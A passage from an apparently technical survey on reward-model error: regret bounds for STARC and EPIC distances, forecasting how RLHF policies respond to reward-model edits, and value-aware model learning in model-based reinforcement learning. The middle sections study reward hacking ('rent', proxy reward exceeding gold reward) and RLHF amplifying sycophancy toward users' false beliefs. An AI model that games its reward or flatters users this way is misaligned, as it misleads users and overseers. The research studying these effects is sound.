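The table shows the distances for the three proxies from the previous section. The original proxy overrates only the worst answer. The bunched proxy ranks every answer correctly but gives answers 1 to 9 nearly equal scores. The reversed proxy ranks only the best answer correctly.

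| | Original proxy | Bunched proxy | Reversed proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARC distance, equal weights | 1.41 | 0.97 | 1.71 |
| STARC distance, reference-policy weights | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.62 |
| Worst-case regret | 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Regret after full optimization | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the original proxy, the worst case is switching from always giving answer 9 to always giving answer 0, which raises the proxy reward from 1 to 2 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0. With reference-policy weights the distance is 0.22, so the constant U must be at least 1/0.22, or about 4.6. If the reference probability of answer 0 were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the distance would be 0.07 and U at least 14. At one in a million, the distance would be 0.007 and U at least 143. The theorem still holds, because each set of weights has its own finite constant, but that constant grows without limit as answer 0 becomes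 rarer under the reference policy.

Equal weights give a more useful guarantee. Let u and û be the standardized true and proxy rewards for n answers, and let p₁ and p₂ list the probabilities that two policies give to each answer. If moving from p₁ to p₂ doesn't lower the proxy reward, then û · (p₁ − p₂) is at most zero, so

u · (p₁ − p₂) ≤ (u − û) · (p₁ − p₂) ≤ √2 · d

The last step uses the fact that two lists of probabilities are never more than √2 apart. The highest and lowest values of u differ by at least 2/√n, because u has length 1 and averages zero. Dividing by this range gives

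Worst-case regret ≤ √(n/2) · d

For ten answers, the constant is about 2.2, so a STARC distance below 0.045 or an EPIC distance below 0.022 would guarantee a regret below 0.1. EPIC's own bound requires an EPIC distance of about 0.001 for the same guarantee.

Worst-case regret can be much higher than the regret training would produce. A policy that gives answer 9 with probability 0.992 and answer 0 otherwise has a mean bunched-proxy reward of 0.992, and so does a policy that always gives answer 1. Switching from the first policy to the second lowers the true reward by 0.88, which is why the proxy has high worst-case regret despite its perfect accuracy. But the switch doesn't increase the proxy reward, and an optimizer that maximizes that reward would end at answer 9.

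### Obstacles for language models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied STARC to a language model's reward model. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reward distances when the true reward is available, which is rare for language models. The closest recent work is *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), which used EPIC to check reward models built on vision-language models. Fine-tuning reduced their distance from the true reward in every environment tested, but these were control tasks with a known true reward. For a chat model, developers would have to measure the distance to a gold reward and accept the gold reward's errors.

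Another obstacle is that the constant √(n/2) grows with the number of possible answers, n. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the constant is about 10²⁵⁰. With different norms, the constant would stay at 2. Each reward would be divided by the difference between its highest and lowest values, and the distance would be the largest gap between the two rescaled rewards on any single answer. But a sample of answers is unlikely to include the one where the gap is largest.

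A STARC distance can also be large when the proxy would do no harm. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with a good and a bad answer, and the proxy is correct except that it multiplies the scores for one prompt by 10. The STARC distance is 0.67 because, under the proxy, a small gain on that prompt outweighs a large loss on the other. A fully optimized policy never has to make that trade-off, since it can choose the best answer to both. With a KL penalty, however, the policy would move much further on the rescaled prompt, because rescaling a prompt's rewards changes the balance between reward and penalty, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* points out.

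A KL penalty also keeps the policy away from most of the policies that the worst case includes. For one prompt, the argument for equal weights can be adapted to a policy that starts at the reference policy and has a coverage coefficient C after training. If d uses reference-policy weights and the proxy reward hasn't fallen,

Fall in true reward ≤ σ · √(C − 1) · d

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward over the reference policy's answers, or 0.29 for the ten answers. With the original proxy at β = 0.5, C is 1.5, so the true reward can fall by at most 0.04. It actually rises by 0.14. At β = 0.1, C is 985 and the limit is 1.97, which is no guarantee at all on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true reward falls by 0.55.

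## Can a policy's response be forecast before training?

EPIC and STARC compare a proxy with the true reward, but developers of language models usually have a narrower problem. Their reward model gives too much credit for something, such as headers and bullet points, and they want to know how a repaired version would change the policy they are training. Normally they find out by training on the repaired version. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* that developers can predict much of the change beforehand, using only samples from the current policy and the scores that the old and new reward models give them.

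### From the KL penalty to a covariance

The aim is to predict how the average of a feature over the policy's answers will change with training. A feature f is any number that a program or a judge can assign to an answer, such as its length, its number of headers, or 1 if it ends with a summary and 0 if it doesn't.

At the exact optimum of KL-penalized training, π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), for a reward r. If r varies little compared with β, then e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and

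E_π[f] ≈ E_π₀[f · (1 + r/β)] / E_π₀[1 + r/β] ≈ E_π₀[f] + Cov(f, r)/β

The covariance Cov(f, r), taken over the reference policy's answers, is the average of f · r minus the average of f times the average of r. It is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to score higher. Switching from r_old to r_new changes the feature's average by about Cov(f, Δr)/β, where Δr = r_new − r_old.

A single policy update leads to nearly the same formula. Suppose that the update multiplies each answer's probability by e^(ηA) and rescales, where A is the answer's score minus the average for the prompt and η is a small step size. By the same expansion, the average of f changes by about η · Cov(f, r), and β drops out. Both derivations give the covariance predictor:

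Change in the average of f ≈ κ · E_x[Cov_x(f, Δr)]

The subscript x means that the covariance is calculated over answers to the same prompt, because training can only move probability among those. The coefficient κ is 1/β if training reaches the optimum, and about η times the number of steps early on. Because κ is positive in both cases, the covariance gives the direction of the change. Developers need some other way to find the size of the change.

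For a yes-or-no feature with frequency p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average score between answers with and without the feature. Luo and colleagues' forecast of wrong-object failures in robots uses the same idea. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, applied the idea to answers that endorse a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-n made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as expected from the sign of the gap.

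Both approximations have exact versions. Shapira and colleagues prove that the full change at the optimum is Cov(f, e^(r/β)) divided by the average of e^(r/β). For one update, the exact change is the covariance between f and the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) tested the equation on a 2-billion-parameter model they trained with GRPO on school maths problems. Its estimates of how internal features changed at each update correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes. But the probability ratios are known only after the update, so the equation can account for a run step by step but can't forecast it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a related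 framework for why traits become more common during training.

### What a feature's price leaves out

A more obvious approach is to find out what the reward model pays for. Delete all the headers from an answer, keep every other character, and see how far the score falls. Wang and colleagues call the average fall the feature's price. If an edit to the reward model changes only the prices of known features, then Δr is the sum of each feature times its price change per unit, and the covariance predictor becomes the price predictor:

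Change in the average of f_k ≈ κ · Σ_j Cov(f_k, f_j) · Δp_j

Here Δp_j is the change in the price of feature j, and the covariances are again within prompts.

The two predictors differ when the edit changes scores in ways that the list of feature effects doesn't cover. Length is the main example, because nobody can shorten an answer and keep everything else the same. Training also shifts probability among the answers that the policy actually writes, not between an answer and a copy with its headers removed. The answers with more headers may also be longer or differ in other ways that the new reward model scores differently.

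The predictor based on each feature's effect on the proxy reward also assumes that these effects add up, which they may not. On 18,537 answers, deleting the headers and bold text lowered the proxy reward by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting the list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.485, more than the 0.202 expected if the effects added up.

### Planting known changes

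To test the predictors, the researchers needed edits whose content they knew. They used a policy, a proxy and the gold reward from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues that four of the researchers had co-written. The policy and proxy each have 1.7 billion parameters and start from the same Qwen3 base model. After 600 steps of training on the proxy, the policy's answers contained an average of 16.5 header or bold elements and 15.5 list markers, 39% of answers closed with a summary, and 3% ended with a list of external resources. The researchers' edits changed the reward for these four features.

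The researchers changed how much a feature contributed to the proxy's score by retraining the proxy on its original 3,000 pairs plus 2,997 new ones, most of which paired an answer with a copy that lacked one feature. The labels were probabilities. To keep a feature's contribution the same, they used σ(gap), the preference probability implied by the original proxy's scores. To raise or lower the contribution, they added or subtracted a fixed amount from the gap before applying σ. Eight edited reward models combined increases and decreases for the four features. A ninth, the placebo, kept the original proxy's labels for every pair, so the researchers could separate the effect of changing the contributions from the effect of retraining.

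The six starting policies came from runs with different random seeds, each trained for 50 steps on the placebo. Each policy then branched into nine runs of 200 steps, one for each reward model, for 54 in total. Before any of the 54 runs, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, computed both predictors and fixed the analysis plan. They measured each edit's effect as the difference from the placebo run with the same starting policy.

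A rule set in advance excluded two of the eight edits from the main analysis because they made answers so long that 30% and 48% of them hit the length limit. The other six edits and four priced features give 24 changes to forecast. For 20 of these, the covariance forecast had the same sign for all six starting policies, and all 20 went in the forecast direction by steps 160 to 200. This is a weak test because the price predictor also got all 20 right, and most people would guess that rewarding headers more produces more headers.

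The two predictors differ in how well they forecast the size of the changes. The table gives the share of the response that each one explained, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared forecast errors to the sum of squared changes. The rows for individual features come from the main experiment.

| | Covariance | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, steps 160–200 | 82% | 50% |
| – headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
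| – list markers | 91% | 66% |
| – length | 84% | 7% |
| Repeat with GRPO | 75% | 55% |
| Real reward-model upgrades, κ refitted | 77% | 30% |

Almost all of the covariance predictor's advantage comes from length. The price predictor did better on headers and bold text. With the two excluded edits restored, the covariance predictor still explains 83%, but the price predictor explains only 15%.

Wang and colleagues fitted κ to the same runs, with one value per feature, so the 82% is not purely a forecast. This probably matters little, since a single κ for all three features also gives 82%. Still, the best evidence comes from real upgrades, where they reused the κ values from the first experiment. Starting from three of the policies, they replaced the original proxy with reward models trained on 20,000 or 80,000 pairs. The forecasts for the three policies agreed on seven directions, all of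 them correct. The covariance predictor explained 66% of the response, or 74% when they added the other three starting policies. The clearest miss was an upgrade to a Llama-based reward model, after which the policy added more than three times as many headers as forecast.

β alone is not enough to predict the size of a response. At the optimum κ would be 1/β, or 200 in the main experiment, but the fitted values were between 41 and 49. In further runs, Wang and colleagues increased the reward for formatting and trained with three values of β. Dividing β by four should have quadrupled the eventual increase in formatting, but that increase only went from 3.9 to 7.4 elements per answer. The initial speed hardly depended on β. They suggest that training behaves as if it had an extra KL penalty, possibly because of finite step sizes or the clipping of updates.

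### A ranking that reversed

Developers care about headers mainly because headers can raise the proxy reward without making the answer better. The same formula can forecast this effect directly if the feature f is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, a difference Wang and colleagues call rent. The forecast doesn't require a list of the tricks a policy might use.

The table orders the six edits from the highest forecast rent to the lowest. The forecast column shows the raw covariance, without κ. The last two columns show the observed changes relative to the placebo, in standard deviations.

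| Headers and bold | List markers | Summary | Resource list | Forecast | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Up | Same | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Up | Down | Down | Up | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| Up | Up | Up | Up | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Up | Up | Down | Same | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| Down | Down | Down | Same | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
| Down | Up | Down | Up | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

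The forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly over steps 20 to 30, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94, but by steps 160 to 200 the correlation had fallen to −0.77. The edit that looked best in the forecast and after 30 steps of real training ended with the most rent, so a short trial run would have misled developers too.

With only six edits, chance alone would produce a correlation of −0.77 or lower about 5% of the time. But the reversal also appeared when the researchers equalized the spread of the reward models' scores (−0.60), which acts as a step size under RLOO, and when they used GRPO (−0.83). Both repeats used the same six edits, so they rule out some explanations but don't show how common such reversals are.

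The forecast for the three real upgrades was that rent would fall and gold reward would rise, most with the Qwen model fitted to 80,000 pairs and least with the Llama model. The upgrades were still in this order at step 200, when gold reward had risen by 0.273 standard deviations with that Qwen model and 0.068 with the Llama model. Three upgrades would match a forecast order by chance one time in six, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

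Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by how far the policy moves. The edits with the largest late rise in rent were mostly those that had moved the policy furthest from its starting point in KL divergence, beyond what the placebo did. The policy moved furthest after edits that lowered the reward for headers, which it was producing in large numbers. None of the real upgrades lowered that reward. The five measured features account for hardly any of the late rise in rent. If the changes in those features are valued at their initial effect on rent, they predict an average change of −0.011, but the actual change was 0.118.

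They found this pattern after seeing the results, so they ran a new test with a price rise and a price cut of equal size. The policy again moved further after the cut in all nine comparisons. But the gold reward did not consistently fall more when the policy moved further, so the test supports only half of the explanation.

More directly, the covariance itself changes during training. After 400 steps with a reward model that gave less reward for formatting, the pressure to remove formatting had doubled at β = 0.02. At β = 0.005 it had changed sign, so this reward model now favored more formatting than the placebo did. Wang and colleagues do not know why. A forecast made from the initial policy cannot account for these changes.

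Some outcomes may be impossible to forecast from the starting policy. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt suggested an answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. When 75% of the suggestions were right, two of three trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test, and the third did not. All three runs started from the same model with the same settings and differed only in their random seeds, which also determined the questions drawn, so a forecast from that model would have been practically the same for each run.

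A good forecast of rent can still be a poor forecast of quality. Wang and colleagues applied their formula to 13 older modifications of the reward, such as length penalties and random checks against the gold reward. The forecast correlated with the ranking by rent at 0.91 to 0.99, although they already knew the outcomes when they designed this test. For gold reward, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.51. A modification can reduce rent by lowering the proxy reward, without improving the answers.

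### Forecasting the ten answers

In the ten-answer case, the proxy is right about every answer except answer 0, the worst, which it scores at 2. To forecast the quality of the trained policy, let f be the true reward R and treat the whole proxy as the change in reward. Over the reference policy's answers, the average of R · R̂ is 0.3906, so

Cov(R, R̂) = 0.3906 − 0.555 × 0.557 = 0.081

Dividing by β gives the forecast gain in mean true reward. The table also shows a forecast for repairing the proxy by changing answer 0's score from 2 to 0.

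| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the proxy: forecast gain | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Training on the proxy: actual gain | 0.14 | −0.55 |
| Repairing the proxy: forecast benefit | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Repairing the proxy: actual benefit | 0.01 | 0.94 |

The first forecast is close at β = 0.5 but has the wrong sign at β = 0.1. A developer could at least tell that the forecast at β = 0.1 was wrong, because a gain of 0.81 would raise the mean true reward to 1.37, above the maximum of 1.

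The forecast does not show how much the repair matters. The repair changes the score of only one answer, which has probability 0.001, so the covariance between that change and the true reward is only 0.0011. A developer relying on that figure might skip the repair, even though at β = 0.1 it turns a nearly useless policy into a very good one. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar case, in which rare answers with very high scores reverse the direction of change as optimization gets stronger.

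Their exact formula would give the right results here only if it used the true probabilities. In practice, developers have only samples. When they draw 16 answers from the reference policy, 98.4% of the time answer 0 is not among them, and no formula can detect the error from a sample without it.

Recomputing the covariance during training does help. Shapira and colleagues prove that as 1/β increases, the average of any feature changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward being optimized, measured under the current policy. At β = 0.5, the covariance of true and proxy reward has fallen from 0.081 to 0.053. It reaches zero at a β of about 0.32, where the mean true reward peaks at 0.73. By then answer 0 has a probability of about 6%, and a sample of 16 answers contains it about 60% of the time. A developer who could score those samples with the true reward, or a good gold reward,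 would see the problem in time to stop.

### Computing and updating the forecast

For a team with two candidate reward models, the procedure by Wang and colleagues comes down to this:

1. Sample about 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy, with the same sampling settings as in training.
2. Score them with both reward models, on the scale that training will use. For GRPO, also divide each model's scores by their standard deviation within the prompt.
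3. For every behavior of interest, such as length or refusals, compute the covariance with the score difference within each prompt, and average over prompts.
4. Do the same with a gold reward or a stronger judge, to forecast quality.
5. Read the signs as directions. To forecast sizes, fit κ on an earlier edit in the same training setup.

Forecasting takes little compute compared with training. Sampling, scoring and fitting for all the reward models in the study took under 100 GPU-hours, while the reported training runs took about 2,950. Steps 1 to 3 also need no gold reward, so the forecast of behavior is easier to get than a distance such as EPIC. The forecast of quality does need a gold reward, and is only as good as that reward.

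During training, the team should track the KL divergence from the starting policy and repeat the calculation on fresh samples at a checkpoint, particularly after an edit that lowers the reward for something the policy does often. If the covariance has changed in size or sign, the original forecast no longer applies. The right interval between checks is unknown. Wang and colleagues tested one policy with 1.7 billion parameters, almost entirely with proxies built on the same base model, and their ranking by rent held at 30 steps but had reversed by 200. The ranking could reverse sooner with a larger policy, a higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty.

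## What do decision-aware and value-equivalent learning ask of a model?

Developers also fit a model for accuracy and then optimize against it in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. The environment model takes a state and an action and returns a probability for each possible next state. As with reward models, developers usually fit it by maximum likelihood, here making the observed transitions as probable as possible. Researchers have spent about a decade developing alternatives that fit the model for the decisions it will support.

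### Accurate predictions, poor decisions

The usual method has two separate objectives:

Fitting: maximize Σ log P̂(s′|s, a) over the observed transitions

Planning: choose the actions with the highest expected total reward under P̂

P̂ is the environment model. Reward appears only in the second objective, so fitting treats an error that ruins the plan the same as one that has no effect on it. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. On test data from expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to yield more reward, with many exceptions. On test data that covered the whole range of states, likelihood and reward had no clear relationship.

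Lambert and colleagues also deliberately made a good cart-pole model worse for planning. An agent planning with the original model earned a reward of 176. They adjusted the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower that reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood on held-out data. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a model can fit held-out data well and still be poor for planning, though it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. They did see a milder version of the problem in ordinary training. When they trained cart-pole models on data from the whole range of states, control eventually got worse while the likelihood on held-out data was still improving.

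A less accurate model can lead to a better decision. Suppose, for example, that an agent must open one of two doors. Each door leads to a room that may contain a prize worth 10 and has a light that doesn't matter to the agent. A small model can get only the prizes or the light right. The "light model" is right about the light and slightly wrong about the prizes, while the "prize model" is right about the prizes and badly wrong about the light.

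| | Truth | Light model | Prize model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on, either room | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| Prize behind left door | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Prize behind right door | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Average KL divergence from the truth | 0 | 0.013 | 0.637 |
| Door the agent chooses | Left | Right | Left |
| Average prize it wins | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The KL divergence here is how much lower a model's average log-likelihood is than a perfect model's. It is about 50 times larger for the prize model than for the light model, so maximum likelihood would select the light model, and the agent would go to the wrong door.

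The choice of loss matters only when limited capacity or data forces a model to make errors, because a perfect model would be best for every purpose. Most model-based algorithms still train for accurate prediction, according to the survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023).

### Weighting errors by their effect on value

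Lambert and colleagues tried a simple remedy, giving more weight to transitions closer to the best trajectory. This improved cart-pole control when data were scarce, but it required knowing the best trajectory in advance. Using only points very close to that trajectory made control worse, because the model was then unreliable whenever the cart strayed from it.

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, base the weighting instead on the value function V(s), the expected discounted reward from state s onward. If the rewards are known, a planner that works with values scores each action by

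r(s, a) + γ · E[V(S′)]

where S′ is the next state. The environment model affects this score only through the average of V(S′). Value-aware model learning (VAML) therefore penalizes errors in that average:

Loss = E_(s, a)[ max over V in F of (E_P[V(S′)] − E_P̂[V(S′)])² ]

P is the real environment, and F is the set of value functions the planner might use. Taking the maximum over F guards against the worst case, because nobody knows the right value function while fitting the model.

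In the example with two doors, V is 10 for a room with a prize and 0 for one without. The light model's average is off by 1 for the left door and by 0.5 for the right, so its loss is 0.625. The prize model's loss is zero, so VAML selects it.

A good likelihood does still limit the error in value:

|E_P[V(S′)] − E_P̂[V(S′)]| ≤ √(2 · KL(P ‖ P̂)) · max|V|

But the limit can be far too high. For the prize model it is 11.3, more than the prize itself, although the actual error is zero. *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) gives an extreme case in which every value function in F is constant. All models then have zero loss, no matter how low a probability they assign to the data.

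The result depends heavily on F. If F also contained a function worth 10 when the light is on, the prize model's loss would rise to 24, and VAML would select the light model. Developers who know little about the value function might include in F any function that changes gradually from one state to the next. The worst-case error is then the Wasserstein distance between the real and predicted distributions of next states, as *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

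The maximum over F is often hard to compute, so Farahmand replaced it with the value functions that planning actually produces. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts from a rough value function V₀ and improves it repeatedly:

V_(k+1)(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V_k(S′)] }

Each round uses the environment only to average V_k, so a model that computes this average correctly is as good as the real environment for that round. The iterative version of VAML therefore alternates between fitting the model to the current V_k and using the model to compute V_(k+1). Farahmand proved that, with enough data, the error in each round approaches that of the best model available, and bounded the effect of these errors on the final policy.

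### Predict, then optimize

Many decisions involve only one step. A delivery company predicts travel times and then picks the shortest route, or an investor predicts returns and then picks a portfolio. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training the predictor on the cost of the resulting decision. Let c be the list of true costs, ĉ the predicted costs, and v*(c) the decision that is cheapest at costs c. Their loss is

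Regret = cᵀv*(ĉ) − cᵀv*(c)

where cᵀv is the cost of decision v at the true costs. If costs are negative rewards, this is the regret of a fully optimized policy on a single prompt.

The left door has a true cost of −6 and the right door has a true cost of −5. The light model predicts −5 and −5.5, so the agent goes right and the regret is −5 − (−6) = 1. A prediction of −60 and −5 would be much less accurate but have zero regret, because the agent would go left.

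If a predictor gave every option the same cost, all decisions would look equally good. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2023) explains that the definition of the loss assumes the decision-maker picks the worst of the tied options, so that a predictor can't get a low loss this way.

Regret is hard to train on directly. Small changes in the prediction usually leave the decision unchanged, so the loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps when the decision switches. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a convex upper bound called SPO+. For two options it comes to

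max(0, true gap − 2 · predicted gap)

where each gap is the advantage of the truly better option. The light model has a true gap of 1 and a predicted gap of −0.5, so its SPO+ loss is 2. Raising the predicted gap lowers the loss steadily, even before the agent switches doors, and the loss reaches zero when the predicted gap is half the true one.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, under mild conditions, minimizing the average SPO+ loss also minimizes the average regret. A later paper, *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021), bounds the regret when the SPO+ loss is near but not at its minimum. In experiments on shortest paths and portfolios, Elmachtoub and Grigas found the largest gains when the prediction model was misspecified, meaning that no choice of parameters could make it correct.

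### Value equivalence

VAML gives each model a score. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked instead which models are interchangeable for planning. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which takes any function v of the state and computes one step of a value calculation for a policy π:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ · v(S′)], with A drawn from π and S′ from the model

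Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if they give the same T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱. In the example, the prize model is value equivalent to the real environment for all policies and for every function that depends only on the prize. Adding even one function that depends on the light to 𝒱 means they are no longer value equivalent.

Adding policies to Π or functions to 𝒱 can shrink the class of acceptable models but never enlarge it. The true model always belongs to the class, and it is the only member left when Π contains every policy and 𝒱 every function. Some additions have no effect. If the rewards are known, two models that agree on v₁ and v₂ also agree on every weighted sum of them, so adding those sums to 𝒱 rules out no more models. Similarly, if Π has a policy for each action that always takes that action, adding other policies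 rules out no more models.

For m independent policies and k independent functions, with |S| states and |A| actions, Grimm and colleagues prove that the class has at most

|S| · (|S| · |A| − m · k)

dimensions, or numbers that can still vary freely. With ten states and four actions, a transition model has 360 free numbers. Four policies and five functions leave at most 200, and ten functions leave none. A developer who can restrict 𝒱 to a few functions therefore has many acceptable models to choose from, and some may be much simpler than the real environment.

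They also prove that maximum likelihood can miss an available value-equivalent model, as it does in the example with two doors. They then collected data with random actions, fitted models by likelihood or by value equivalence, planned with each model, and tested the resulting policy in the real environment. The tasks included a four-room maze and a game of catching a falling ball. They limited each model's capacity by restricting the rank of its transition matrix, which is the number of independent patterns the matrix can contain. The value-equivalent models led to better policies at every reported capacity, and the advantage was largest when capacity was lowest.

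In one set of these tests, 𝒱 contained the true value functions of random policies, which an agent in a new environment would not have. In another, Grimm and colleagues filled 𝒱 with functions the agent could represent, such as randomly generated neural networks. Value equivalence still did better on catch and cart-pole, so its advantage does not depend on knowing true values. However, all of these tests used small tasks.

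### Proper value equivalence and MuZero

The definition leaves developers to choose 𝒱, and with too many functions the model has to reproduce irrelevant detail. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed this choice by applying the Bellman operator over and over. Whatever function the calculation starts from, it converges to the policy's own value function, v_π. They call a model proper value equivalent for Π if

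ṽ_π = v_π for every policy π in Π

where ṽ_π is the value function of π in the model. This is stricter than the equivalence behind STARC, which requires two reward functions only to rank policies in the same order.

Many models can satisfy this condition even when Π contains every policy. A model of a video game could get the background completely wrong if the background never affects the score. In a model that Grimm and colleagues fitted to the maze of four rooms, the agent could make diagonal moves that the real maze does not allow. These errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value.

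If every policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, then the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment, so an agent that maximizes average reward can safely plan with the model. It is enough to check the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state.

Leaving out even one deterministic policy can break the guarantee. Suppose a developer checks only "always go right" in the two-door example. A model that puts the prize behind the right door 50% of the time and behind the left door 40% of the time would pass but send the agent to the wrong door.

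Grimm and colleagues use this theory to explain MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached top performance in chess, Go and Atari video games. MuZero plans with a model that does not have to predict the board or the screen. Leaving aside some details of the program, its model minimizes

Σ_k [(V_(t+k) − v(z_k))² + (r_(t+k) − r̃(z_k))²]

where z_k is the model's internal state after k imagined steps, v and r̃ are the value and reward it predicts from that state, and r_(t+k) is the reward the program really received. The target V_(t+k) adds up the next few real rewards and a later value estimate. Under a smoothness assumption, a constant multiple of this loss is at least as large as the squared error in proper value equivalence for the current policy. Lowering the loss therefore pushes that error down too.

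This covers only one policy, but the guarantee for planning requires covering all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues therefore stored some of MuZero's earlier policies with their estimated value functions, and trained the model to predict those values as well. On 57 Atari games, this improved the median score after 500 million frames by a small but significant amount.

### When the value estimates are wrong

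Value-aware losses are circular because the agent needs a value function to fit the model and a model to learn the value function. Early in training, the value estimates are poor, and a model fitted to them may ignore something that later turns out to matter.

Planning further ahead reduces the harm. For a current estimate v of the true value function v_π, Grimm and colleagues prove that

‖v_π − T̃ᵏv_π‖ ≤ (γᵏ + γⁿ) · ‖v_π − v‖ + ‖Tⁿv − T̃ᵏv‖

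The left side is the model's error on the true value function after k steps. The right side contains the error in the estimate and the difference between n steps in the environment and k steps in the model, which the agent can measure. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the estimate's error is scaled to 70% of its size when k and n are both 10, but to only 1% when both are 50. However, totals over 50 real steps vary more by chance than totals over 10.

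Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) report in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that value-aware methods tended to do worse in practice than likelihood-based ones. They identify two causes. First, a value function is unreliable for states unlike those in its training data, yet a model can get a low loss by predicting such a state if it happens to have the right estimated value. Second, when the value function later changes, the model's prediction may be too far from the real next state for the model to recover. On a pendulum swing-up task, iterative VAML had the lowest value error when the model and value function were linear, but it quickly diverged with neural networks.

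Their alternative, VaGraM, keeps the ordinary squared error but weights each dimension j of the state by how sensitive the value function is to it:

Loss = Σ_j (∂V/∂s_j)² · (ŝ_j − s′_j)²

VaGraM takes the value function's slope at the observed next state s′, where the estimate is more reliable. The predicted state ŝ has to stay close to s′ in every dimension that matters. If the slope is 10 in one dimension and 0.1 in another, an error in the first counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in the second. VaGraM performed about as well as a leading likelihood-based method on standard simulated robot tasks, and it performed better when the model was small or the state included irrelevant dimensions.

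### Do these losses beat likelihood?

The value-aware losses themselves have a further flaw. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual way of estimating them from samples favors models with too little randomness. The estimate compares the value of one next state sampled from the model with the value of one observed next state. It therefore includes the variance of the model's samples as well as the error in the average, and training can reduce that variance by making the model more certain.

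The left door in the example shows how large this bias can be. If the model predicts a prize with probability p, the sampled loss is 100 times the chance that the prediction and the outcome differ:

100 · [0.6 · (1 − p) + 0.4 · p] = 60 − 20p

The correct value of p is 0.6, but the loss keeps falling until p = 1, where the model predicts the prize with certainty. Subtracting the variance of the model's samples, 100 · p · (1 − p), from the loss leaves (10p − 6)² + 24, which is lowest at p = 0.6. Voelcker and colleagues make this correction by estimating the variance from at least two model samples.

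They tested the corrected loss on 1,000 small random environments, using models too small to represent the transitions fully. Models trained with it predicted values more accurately than models fitted by minimizing KL divergence, which amounts to maximum likelihood, except when the environment was nearly deterministic. But the test measured only how accurately the models predicted the value of a fixed policy, so it does not show that the corrected loss leads to better decisions.

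In larger tests, they trained agents on seven simulated tasks with humanoid and dog bodies. The correction clearly helped on the humanoid tasks when one loss trained both the model and the value function, as in MuZero, and made less difference on the dog tasks. These experiments compared value-aware losses with one another, so they cannot show whether any of these losses beats likelihood. Nearly all the agents had an additional loss that trained the model to predict the next state's internal representation. For models with random outputs, this loss was itself a negative log-likelihood. Agents made no real progress on the humanoid tasks without a loss of this kind.

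The evidence so far therefore favors value-aware losses when the model is small or the observations contain many irrelevant details, but it does not settle the comparison for large models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that supporters of value-aware learning expect its advantage to grow with the number of dimensions in the observations. The survey contrasts this approach with world models that learn to reconstruct every pixel, including those irrelevant to reward.

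### New tasks and risk

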